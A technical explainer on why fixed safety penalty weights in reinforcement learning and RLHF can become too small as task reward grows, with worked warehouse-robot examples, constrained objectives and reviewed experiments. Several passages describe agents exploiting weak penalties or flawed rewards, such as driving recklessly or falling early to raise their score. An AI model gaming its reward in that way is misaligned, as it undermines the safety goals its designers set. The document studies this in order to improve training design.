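# Fixed safety penalty weights that stop working as task reward grows in training

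## How a safety penalty enters a training objective

A safety penalty is a term that designers subtract from a machine-learning system's reward during training to discourage unsafe behaviour. The term is a measurement of that behaviour, such as a count of a robot's collisions or a harmfulness score for a chatbot's answer, multiplied by a number called the penalty weight. Designers often choose the weight before training begins and never change it, but the rest of the objective changes. Engineers rescale rewards, the models that score answers may start to produce a wider range of scores, and a more capable system can find larger gains in behaviour that the penalty should deter. A weight that was large enough early in training can then be too small, but a weight set much higher to allow for this can keep the system from learning its task at all.

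### A robot with a reward and a cost

Safety penalties of this kind are used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. For example, a warehouse delivery robot chooses a speed and direction at each moment based on the situation its sensors detect. The rule it uses to choose is its policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a function from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. Because the policy assigns probabilities, the robot can try different actions in the same situation and learn which work better.

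Reward is what the robot earns at each step, say one point for each parcel it delivers, so faster delivery earns more. Return is the total reward over an episode, here a working day. Cost is a separate number that measures unsafe behaviour, here one unit per collision. Because days vary, training uses average return and average cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which robots cross cluttered spaces, also separates reward from cost. Robots that OpenAI trained there on reward alone often ran into the clutter, so in those tasks at least, performance and safety conflict.

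The algorithms that matter here improve a policy by policy-gradient training. The robot works for a while, and the algorithm compares each outcome with the one it expected from the same situation. The difference is the advantage: how much better an outcome was than expected. If the robot usually finishes on 30 points from a given position, and a day on which it took the left aisle finishes on 33, the left aisle has an advantage of 3 and training raises its probability. Had the day finished on 28, training would have lowered it. In symbols, the policy moves in the direction given by the average of

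advantage × ∇ log π(action | situation)

where π is the policy and ∇ marks the gradient with respect to its adjustable parameters. A safety penalty that forms part of the reward reaches the policy only through this comparison. If a shortcut adds 6 points of return and 5 points of expected penalty, it still comes out 1 point ahead of the ordinary route, and training makes the shortcut more common, collisions included.

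### A price on collisions or a limit on them

The penalised objective puts both numbers into one sum:

maximise R(π) − w × C(π)

Here R(π) is the policy's average return, C(π) its average cost and w the penalty weight. The constrained objective keeps them apart:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the cost limit, the highest average cost a policy may have, and a policy within the limit is called feasible. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the Safety Gym paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives the general version, in which a task can have several cost functions, each with a limit that a person picks. It also mentions stricter limits, where a designer caps the chance that a day's collisions exceed some number, the average number of collisions over the worst days, or the expected cost in every situation.

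The first objective fixes the penalty for unsafe behavior and lets training determine how much of it occurs, while the second fixes how much is allowed and lets the penalty vary. OpenAI explained the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after the fines. Invented figures for the warehouse robot show how this happens. Suppose the robot can drive in three ways and loses 5 points for each collision.

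| Driving style | Parcels a day | Collisions a day | Score at 1 point per parcel | Score at 3 points per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Brisk | 30 | 1 | 25 | 85 |
| Reckless | 36 | 4 | 16 | 88 |

At one point per parcel, brisk driving scores best. If the warehouse then triples the reward per parcel but leaves the collision penalty unchanged, reckless driving scores best, with four times as many collisions, although nothing about a collision has changed. Under a limit of one collision a day, brisk driving is the best choice at both reward levels.

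The fine needed to keep the robot to brisk driving depends on what the last few parcels are worth, which the designer seldom knows in advance. Ray and colleagues' first complaint about penalties is that no one can check before a training run which weight corresponds to the desired safety level. A weight that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, while one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing, such as a robot that stays safe by never leaving its charging bay.

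Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trace part of the difficulty to units. A weight has no meaning on its own because it relates quantities measured on different scales, here points per collision, whereas a limit is a number of collisions. They also argue that penalties weaken accountability. Raising the limit from one collision a day to two visibly changes the safety requirement, while lowering the penalty from 5 points per collision to 3 also relaxes it but can pass for routine tuning.

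Ramirez and colleagues restrict that argument to firm requirements. When a designer wants less of something but has no threshold in mind, a penalty is more natural than a limit. A penalty also continues to encourage improvement after a limit would have been met. A robot that averages half a collision a day still gains from having none under a penalty, while a limit of one a day gives it no incentive to improve.

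Both objectives depend on a well-specified cost function. If the cost counts collisions with shelves but omits collisions with people, no penalty weight or cost limit will make the robot safe. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. They answer that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that a cost for striking a person should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product.

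### Language models trained from feedback

A language model is also a policy. Its situation is the prompt and the text so far, and its action is the next word or piece of a word. In the standard set-up for reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one response. The response receives a single score at the end, so the return is that score.

The score comes from a reward model, usually a language model that engineers have altered to output one number. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one the higher score. The usual rule, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

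P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that people prefer A, and a lead of 3 points to about 95 per cent. The predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change them, so the zero on a reward model's scale is arbitrary.

Training does not begin from nothing, as it would for most robots, but from a model that already writes well. Engineers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model, and charge the new model for moving away from the copy:

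maximise average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term is the average, over the new model's own responses, of the natural log of (the new model's probability of the response ÷ the reference model's probability of it). A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model contributes about 2.3, which takes 0.23 off its score when β is 0.1. The penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting into text that the reward model scores highly but people would not. The objective has the same form as the robot's, with drift in place of collisions and β in place of w. The KL penalty has become less common, and Lambert notes that many projects that train models to reason on checkable problems have switched it off.

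Harm has to be measured separately from helpfulness, because a helpful answer can be harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators giving one overall ranking would have to resolve that conflict themselves, so Dai and colleagues asked them to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The helpfulness ranking trained the reward model, and the harmlessness ranking trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

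A cost model trained only on rankings would also have an arbitrary zero, so a limit on its scores would be meaningless. The annotators therefore also labelled each response safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Training pushed the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues first aim for a cost of at most zero for every response, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limit the average cost instead. This is a weaker requirement, because responses with strongly negative costs can offset a few harmful ones.

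*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the whole objective in one line:

maximise average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference), subject to average cost ≤ τ

A single training run can have both a fixed weight β on drift and a limit τ on harm. To train on the limit, engineers usually add it to the objective as a penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the result, without the KL term, as reward − λ × (cost − d), where λ is a weight and d is the limit. If λ is fixed, the limit doesn't affect which policy scores best, because λ × d is the same for every policy. The penalty is then just λ times the cost. The limit has an effect only if λ responds to it, so Dai and colleagues adjust λ during training.

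Most of the training in the language-model experiments uses one of two algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes several updates from each batch of experience and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, in one round. PPO estimates advantages using a value model, a second network that predicts the return still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value model and instead samples a group of answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

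PPO set-ups for language models usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing the advantage, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term outside the advantage.

### Why designers set the weights by hand

Fixed weights are appealing largely because they are convenient. A weighted sum is a single objective that standard training code can optimise directly, with no extra variables to store or update. Ramirez and colleagues add that the method only requires the problem to be differentiable, and that each step takes about as much computation as a step without the penalty. They concede that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results.

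DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of a large reasoning model. In the last stage, the reward is the sum of a reasoning term, a general term and a term for staying in one language, each with a weight of 1. For the general term, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belongs to one of the two datasets, and the response to it receives only the matching score, so the formula has no weight that balances helpfulness against safety. That balance presumably depends on the mix of prompts and on how GRPO scales the two kinds of score, neither of which is an obvious safety setting.

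The same report sets β to 0.001, one-fortieth of the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, which came from the same laboratory. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. After each replacement, the penalty applied only to drift from the new reference, so what it penalized changed during training even though β stayed constant.

Schulman and colleagues had already written that it is hard to choose a single β that works well across different problems, or even within one problem, because conditions change during learning. Their β weights a different KL penalty, which discourages a policy from moving away from its own previous version and so keeps each update small. This penalty is meant to keep training stable, not to make the policy safe. Their results only mildly support the concern about a single β. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores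 scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the best fixed β averaged 0.72 and the best adaptive version 0.74.

Still, a safety weight faces the same kind of change. In its first week, the warehouse robot can barely steer, and driving fast only causes collisions. A few months later, it can drive quickly between the shelves and deliver more parcels by doing so, but the fine for a collision is still 5 points. Ray and colleagues also worry that a weight which ends in a safe policy gives no assurance about collisions during training. Even the safety of the final policy is uncertain, because the designer tested the weight on a less capable robot, and a weight that gives acceptable behaviour at one point in training may not give it later.

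## Working out how large a weight must be and when it stops being enough

### The extra return per unit of cost

A penalty weight deters a risky policy if the penalty takes away more than the risk brings in. Take a careful policy with return R₁ and cost C₁, and a risky one with a higher return R₂ and a higher cost C₂. The careful policy has the better penalised score if

R₁ − w × C₁ > R₂ − w × C₂

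which rearranges to

w > (R₂ − R₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

The right-hand side is the marginal trade-off, the extra return gained per extra unit of cost. It has the same units as the weight, so the two are directly comparable.

The rule explains the results for the warehouse robot's three driving styles. Moving from slow to brisk driving gained 10 parcels for one more collision, a trade-off of 10. Moving from brisk to reckless driving gained 6 parcels for three more collisions, a trade-off of 2. A weight of 5 lies between 2 and 10, so brisk driving scored highest. Tripling the reward per parcel raised the trade-offs to 30 and 6, both above 5, so reckless driving then scored highest. In general, to hold the robot to a chosen style, the weight must be above the trade-off for moving from that style to any riskier one, and below the trade-off for moving to it from any safer one.

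If the best achievable return rises smoothly as the cost limit loosens, the rate at which it rises is what economists call the limit's shadow price. The economics tutorial *Mathematical methods for economic theory* shows that this rate equals the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the weight that balances the gradients of return and cost at the best permitted policy. For the robot, the shadow price is the extra return from permitting one more collision.

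Even a badly chosen weight produces a policy that is optimal for some cost limit. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) restates Everett's 1963 theorem that the policy with the highest penalized return at a given weight also has the highest return of all policies whose cost is no greater than its own. A policy with no more cost would have no larger penalty, so if it also had a higher return, its penalized return would be higher too. Everett calls the method "fail-safe" in this sense in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. The theorem does not determine how much cost the chosen policy has, which is what matters for a safety penalty.

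### Changing the units of the reward

Suppose an engineer multiplies every reward by a positive number c and leaves the weight alone. The objective becomes

c × R − w × C = c × (R − (w / c) × C)

The c outside the brackets scales all scores equally, so it doesn't affect how the policies rank. Multiplying the rewards by c therefore changes the ranking in the same way as dividing the weight by c. Adding a constant to every policy's return doesn't change the ranking, because every score changes by the same amount.

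A robot with only two policies illustrates both results. Each day, driving carefully earns 10 points with no collisions, and driving fast earns 14 points with 2 collisions. The penalty weight is 3 throughout.

| Situation | Careful: return, cost | Fast: return, cost | Trade-off | Careful score | Fast score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 0 | 14, 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 40 points added to both | 50, 0 | 54, 2 | 2 | 50 | 48 |
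| Original returns multiplied by 5 | 50, 0 | 70, 2 | 10 | 50 | 64 |
| More skilled robot, original units | 50, 0 | 60, 2 | 5 | 50 | 54 |

Adding 40 points to every policy's return gives the careful policy five times its original return, but the weight works exactly as before. A rising learning curve is therefore not by itself a sign of trouble. This holds only if the added amount is the same for every policy. A bonus for each second of operation would differ between policies if reckless episodes tend to end early in a crash.

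Multiplying the returns by 5 makes the fast policy win, and multiplying the weight by 5 would restore the original order. If the number that records a collision is halved, the weight must double. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports a test of this kind with an agent that had to explore as widely as possible while avoiding holes. After lowering the cost of falling into a hole, the researchers needed a larger weight to get similar results. Their theory had based the weight on the accuracy they wanted from the solution, but they concluded that in practice it should be based on the scales of the reward and the cost.

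Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, tested the effect of reward units in a Safety Gym task with a cost limit of 25. They multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, and let training adjust the penalty weight until the robot met the limit. The three weights ended up almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as the identity predicts, although the weight for the largest rewards was still rising when training stopped. The three runs also learned very differently, because the settings for adjusting the weight suited only one scale of reward. When they rescaled the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part, these differences nearly disappeared.

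The identity also applies to the KL weight β. If the algorithm subtracts the penalty before GRPO divides by the spread of a group's rewards, the division shrinks reward and penalty alike, so it doesn't keep a fixed weight from becoming too small. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on robots that act on camera images and written instructions, notes that the balance in such a set-up stays sensitive to the hand-picked weight.

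### How a sufficient weight becomes insufficient

A failure caused by a change of units is the easiest to repair. It happens when an engineer redefines the reward or switches to a reward model whose scores cover a wider range. If every return has grown by the same factor, multiplying the penalty weight by that factor restores the old balance without a new search for a good weight.

The trade-off can also change while the units stay the same. Suppose customers start ordering goods from the far end of the warehouse, where speed matters more, and the fast policy now earns 18 points while the careful one still earns 10. The trade-off is now 4, so a weight of 3 is too small. The two returns did not change by the same factor, so the engineer has to measure the trade-off again.

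An improvement in safety can have the same effect. If the robot learns to drive fast with one collision a day instead of two, its fast policy scores 14 − 3 = 11 and beats the careful policy, which scores 10. The robot then switches to fast driving and goes from no collisions a day to one.

Newly found behaviour is the hardest cause to anticipate, because records from earlier training don't reveal it. In the last row of the table, practice has raised the careful policy's return to 50, and the robot has discovered a way of driving that earns 60 with 2 collisions. A parcel still adds one point and a collision still subtracts three, so the trade-off has risen from 2 to 5 only because the robot can do more.

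Stooke and colleagues write that the balance between the sizes of reward and cost can shift considerably while an agent learns a single task. *Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about the weight on a KL penalty.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports experiments in four environments with deliberately flawed rewards, varying model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a threshold of capability, and the true reward dropped sharply. The study concerns flawed rewards in general, but a penalty weight that is too small is one such flaw. The trade-off rule also predicts abrupt change. With a weight of 3, the careful policy remains the best and the collision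 count stays the same while the trade-off rises from 2 to 2.9, but at 3.1 the fast policy becomes the best. A long record of few collisions is therefore weak evidence that the weight is still well above the trade-off.

### A weight too large for a beginner

Setting the weight far above any plausible trade-off would avoid these failures, but it can stop the robot from learning to deliver anything. Suppose that in the first week, each day it tries to deliver parcels, the robot earns 1 point and has 3 collisions. The trade-off between trying and standing still is then a third of a point per collision. At a weight of 3, a day of trying scores 1 − 9 = −8 and a day in the charging bay scores 0, so training makes standing still more common. The robot then never gets the practice it needs to learn the careful policy, which earns 10 points with no collisions. A weight below a third would let it practise,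 but deterring fast driving later takes a weight above 2, so no constant weight can do both.

In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot and a simulated person together to get a hospital gown or a T-shirt onto the person. With a reward carried over from earlier work on people dressing themselves, the robot sometimes stretched the garment against the person's neck or shoved the person with large forces. Clegg and colleagues added a penalty on the largest force the person felt. When the penalty had a large weight, the robot and the person avoided the task altogether, because accidental contact was penalized so heavily. A smaller weight produced successful dressing but unsafe contact. Clegg and colleagues solved this by training with a low weight until the dressing succeeded and then continuing with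 a higher one.

Walking robots show the same pattern. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a four-legged robot that could learn to stand still because doing so kept several penalties low. Its designers multiplied the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from 0 to 1 during training. In *GeCCo* (2025), which also trains legged robots, the multiplier on the penalties for wrong foot contacts starts at zero and grows as the terrain gets harder. Another penalty, for foot speeds above 1.75 metres per second when walking, applies only from a certain level of difficulty.

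Schedules like these solve the problem early in training but not the one that comes later. They raise the weight according to the stage of training, regardless of the current safety cost, and someone still has to choose the final value by hand. A low weight early on also means many unsafe attempts, which are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable for a robot among people. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that abrupt changes to the reward can disrupt the value estimates that training relies on, or leave a policy that suits an intermediate objective but not the final one.

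Training raises an adaptive multiplier when cost exceeds a limit and lowers it otherwise, but the multiplier still needs a starting value. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which presents a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, advises that a higher starting value makes early exploration safer but may interfere with the task.

### Limits that no fixed weight can meet

Unlike in the cases so far, sometimes no weight works even at a single moment in training. Suppose slow, brisk and reckless driving cause 0, 1 and 4 collisions a day, as before, but deliver 20, 23 and 36 parcels. Brisk driving beats slow driving only if the weight is below 3. It beats reckless driving, which delivers 13 more parcels with three more collisions, only if the weight is above 4.33. No weight meets both conditions, even though brisk driving is the best of the three under a limit of one collision a day.

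Ramirez and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a continuous choice. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimize the loss, cos x, while keeping the cost, sin x, at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. As x grows, the loss falls and the cost rises, so the best permitted choice is the largest x within the limit, which is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5 that is π/6, with a loss of 0.87.

The penalised version is to minimise

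cos x + w × sin x

The second derivative of cos x + w × sin x is −cos x − w × sin x, which is negative inside the range. The curve therefore bends downwards throughout, so its lowest point must be at one of the ends. The value is 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. If w is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the cost of 1 exceeds the limit. If w is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the cost is zero but the loss is as high as it can be. At exactly 1, the two ends tie. No weight puts the minimum at π/6 or any other point between the ends.

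The Lagrange multiplier for this problem is ε / √(1 − ε²), about 0.58 when ε is 0.5. With that weight, the penalised loss is flat at π/6, the point the designer wants, but only because it reaches its maximum over the range there. The loss is 1.15 at π/6, compared with 0.58 at π/2.

The reduction in loss per unit of cost grows as cost rises. Going from 0 to π/6 lowers the loss by 0.13 and adds 0.5 to the cost, a rate of 0.27 per unit. Going from π/6 to π/2 lowers the loss by 0.87 and adds another 0.5, a rate of 1.73 per unit. A weight low enough to allow the first increase in cost is therefore too low to prevent the second. If the rate fell as cost rose, some weight would stop the policy at the limit.

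Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for such a gap requires knowing the trade-off curve around the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first. An adaptive multiplier found the right x at every limit they tried, but only after they damped its updates. Without damping, it oscillated around the solution or got stuck at one end. Brooks and Geoffrion observed in 1966 that suitable multipliers do not exist for many problems of practical interest.

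A reinforcement-learning policy can get around such gaps by choosing at random. If the original two-policy robot is limited to an average of one collision a day, the best it can do is toss a coin each morning between careful and fast driving, which gives an average return of 12 and an average cost of 1. At a weight of 2, the careful policy, the fast policy and every mixture of them score 10, so the weight does not favor the coin toss over the others. At a slightly lower weight, driving fast every day is best, and at a slightly higher weight, driving carefully every day is best.

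The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general argument that any single reward has an optimal policy that never chooses at random, but under a limit, every non-random policy may fall short of the best random one. In that case, even a reward built with the ideal weight has optimal policies besides that one, and they may break the limit or earn less within it.

The same difficulty arises in very simple tasks when there is more than one requirement. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and, subject to that, as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. If the agent chooses between its two available moves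 with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best possible result.

If rewards replace the requirements, the agent earns 1 point for each step at the base and w points for each step in either region. If w is below 1, it returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, so the two regions together get half instead of the required two thirds. If w is above 1, it earns the most by staying in one region permanently. If w is 1, every step earns the same reward, so all behaviour scores equally. Giving the regions different weights does not help, because the agent then neglects the one with the lower weight.

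How much this matters for safety depends on how close to the limit the designer needs to be. A weight above 2 keeps the two-policy robot well under the limit of one collision a day, but it scores 2 points less than the coin toss would. In the cosine example, the only safe choice gives up all of the possible improvement.

### How much searching it takes

Even when a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 400 points, half from each of two classes, and required that the average probability it gave to one class be at least 70 per cent. Meeting this requirement meant giving up some accuracy. They tried 20 fixed penalty coefficients, zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, and none brought the average to 70 per cent. The 14 smallest left it at 54 per cent or less, and the six largest pushed it to about 75 per cent or more. They then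 used the same 20 numbers as step sizes, which set how fast an adaptive multiplier changes. Fifteen of them brought the average to 70 per cent, with an accuracy of 84 per cent. The closest fixed coefficient, 2.15, gave 74 per cent accuracy because it overshot the target.

This experiment shows how hard a fixed coefficient is to tune, but it doesn't show that no coefficient would work. The adaptive multiplier settled at 1.83, between the tested coefficients 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep in that interval might well hit the target. Using the same grid for the coefficient and the multiplier's step size is also a slightly odd comparison, since they are different quantities. But the average rose from 54 to 75 per cent between those two coefficients, so a designer who searches by factors of two can easily miss the value that works. For the multiplier, any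 step size from 0.00215 to 100 was good enough.

In a second test, they looked for a coefficient that would make a small image classifier keep about half of its connections. They repeatedly divided the interval between 0.001 and 1, and the seventh training run, at 0.221, kept 50.5 per cent. Training with an adaptive multiplier took only 1.6 per cent longer per run, so one run that hits the target takes far less time than seven. Missing the target made little difference to the training score in this case, though. The network that kept only a quarter of its connections scored 99.97 per cent on its training data, against 99.99 per cent for the one on target.

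Finding suitable weights takes much longer when there are several penalties, because the weights have to be tuned together. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a navigation task with three safety or behaviour requirements. Trying seven values for each weight meant testing 343 combinations, and none produced a policy that met all the requirements and did the task well.

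Ramirez and colleagues restrict their case against fixed penalties to firm requirements, and they limit it in other ways too. They accept that the right fixed weight recovers the constrained solution in convex problems, where the trade-off behaves well, but they object that deep learning problems are rarely convex and designers rarely know the right weight. They exempt penalties that apply only to the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model which meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. They reply to the last point that a requirement enforced by a penalty need not carry over any better. That is fair, but neither method then removes the need to check the trained model against its limit.

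### What to log

An engineer needs separate curves for raw return and raw cost, recorded before any rescaling, clipping or weighting. The penalised score alone can mislead, as it did for the two-policy robot, where it rose from 10 to 54 while collisions went from none to two a day. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's return and cost, and the average cost over all of training. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* also advises tracking task success, constraint violations and each component of the reward.

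The spread of each quantity across episodes (e.g. its standard deviation) helps to distinguish the causes of failure. Adding 40 points to every return raises the mean but doesn't change the spread. Multiplying every return by 5 also multiplies the spread by 5, while the cost figures stay the same until the policy changes. If returns spread out without a change to the reward, the robot may have found a new behaviour, and it is worth checking whether the episodes with the highest return also have the highest cost. A wider spread is only a warning sign, since it can also have harmless causes, such as a mix of busy and quiet days.

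To estimate the trade-off itself, an engineer can train at two neighbouring weights and compare the results:

trade-off ≈ (return at lower weight − return at higher weight) / (cost at lower weight − cost at higher weight)

If each run has found the best policy for its weight, the estimate must lie between the two weights, because the riskier policy scores better at the lower weight and the safer policy scores better at the higher one. An estimate outside that range suggests noise or unfinished training. For the original robot, a weight of 1.5 leads to fast driving and a weight of 3 to careful driving, and the estimate is (14 − 10) / (2 − 0) = 2. After the robot discovers the policy worth 60 points, both runs end with 2 collisions a day, so neither weight is large enough any more. Repeating the test with weights of 3 and 6 gives the new trade-off of 5.

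When the two costs are close together, the division magnifies any noise, so the estimate requires several runs at each weight. It should also be repeated during training, since a value measured early on may be far too low once the robot is skilled.

The designer can use the same records to choose the next weight to try. With a single cost, Brooks and Geoffrion's method amounts to taking the two earlier runs, one on each side of the cost limit, whose mixture gives the highest return at the limit. The next weight is the difference in their returns divided by the difference in their costs, which gives the two policies equal scores. If training at that weight finds a policy with a higher score, the designer adds it to the set and repeats the process. If no such policy exists, no fixed weight will single out a cost between those of the two runs. The designer then has to accept the safer policy,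 mix the two, or give up the fixed weight.

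## Testing fixed weights in simulated control tasks

Researchers can test a fixed penalty weight on simulated robots in several ways. Training one robot with several weights and comparing the finished policies shows how much the choice of weight matters. Using the same weight on several robots shows whether a good choice for one works for the others. To find out whether a weight stops working as a robot improves, researchers must hold it constant throughout a training run and check whether safety violations increase along with task reward. Most of the evidence comes from finished policies, so it bears on this question only indirectly.

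### One set of weights on six robots

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) make an early case against fixed weights. They observe that a policy's expected return rises during training, and suggest that a fixed weight is therefore likely to produce a poor policy. Early in training, a large weight may lead the agent to learn to keep the penalty low before it learns to earn any reward, and then get stuck with that behavior. They do not argue that the weight becomes too small later in training.

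"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" introduces RCPO, an algorithm that adjusts the penalty weight during training, and compares it with fixed weights on six robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The penalty was on the torque that a robot applied to its motors, since high torque shortens a motor's life, and the limit on average torque was 25 per cent. Each robot was trained for a million steps with PPO at a fixed weight of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 or 100, and then again with RCPO, whose weight starts at 0. Each cell below gives the average torque and then the return.

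| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
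| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24.0%, 72.7 |

At a weight of 0.1, the four robots with the highest unpenalised returns all met the limit, while Humanoid and Swimmer, which have the lowest, did not. Tessler and colleagues conclude the opposite, that robots which reach a high return need a larger weight to meet the limit. The trade-off rule doesn't imply their conclusion either. A robot may earn most of its return with very little torque, and the weight only has to exceed the extra return from the last units of torque, which the experiment did not measure.

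The results do support the weaker claim that the same weight can have very different effects on different robots. At a weight of 0.1, Ant lost 23 per cent of its return and more than halved its torque. HalfCheetah lost all of its return. Swimmer lost more than four fifths of its return and used slightly more torque than before.

Some of these differences are probably noise. A weight of 0.00001 takes almost nothing off the reward, so those runs effectively repeat the runs with no penalty. Yet Hopper's return was 1,768 in one and 2,611 in the other, and Swimmer's torque was 37.4 per cent in one and 30.4 per cent in the other. Humanoid's return was also nearly twice as high with a weight of 0.1 as with no penalty, which suggests that a million steps were too few for it to find its best policy.

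Humanoid may fail at a weight of 100 for a different reason. The algorithm applies the penalty at every step, while the limit applies to average torque. If the penalty for walking exceeds the reward at each step, a robot whose episode ends when it falls can improve its score by falling early, without lowering its average torque. A return of 119 would be consistent with such short episodes.

RCPO exceeded the limit on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah by at most 1.7 percentage points. Tessler and colleagues count these results as near-feasible but concede that RCPO did not win on Walker2d and that the Hopper result is unclear. On Walker2d, the run with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times RCPO's reward. RCPO did best on Swimmer, where it earned a reward of 72.7 within the limit, compared with 11.7 for the only fixed weight that met the limit.

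The comparison puts fixed weights at a disadvantage because the tested values are so far apart. The weights 0.00001 and 0.1 differ by a factor of 10,000. On HalfCheetah, the smaller one left torque at 40.8 per cent and the larger one eliminated the return, so any useful fixed weight would lie in the untested range between them. The experiment shows that trying four widely spaced values is a poor way to choose a weight, but not that a careful search would have failed.

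### Penalties that start small

Research on legged robots gives better support to the worry about early training. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 32 kilograms. They report that low penalties on joint torque and speed produce unnatural motion, while high penalties make a robot stand still. They therefore multiplied every cost, except the one for the task itself, by a factor k. It started at 0.3 and changed at each training iteration by the rule

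k ← k^0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 makes it slightly larger. With these settings, k reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot learns to move before it learns to move economically.

The resulting policies worked on the real ANYmal, which ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25 per cent faster than its previous record. It is hard to tell how much the schedule contributed, because Hwangbo and colleagues' comparisons vary the motor model but not the schedule. The schedule also needs tuning. They recommend watching the first hundred iterations to find a starting value at which the robot doesn't stand still, and choosing the rate so that k almost reaches 1 by the end of training, which requires guessing how long training will last.

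Hwangbo and colleagues spent about two days tuning the costs for walking and running, and about a week on a policy that gets the robot back on its feet after a fall. The recovery policy took longer partly because of safety. They found it difficult to express hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts as costs, and had to revise the cost function several times. A schedule does not help with that, since it only scales costs that a designer has already written down.

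*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the same tendency to stand still in the Solo12 robot and borrows the method from Hwangbo and colleagues. The same observation on two robots suggests that the suitable weight changes during a training run, although here a constant weight fails at the start, because it is too large.

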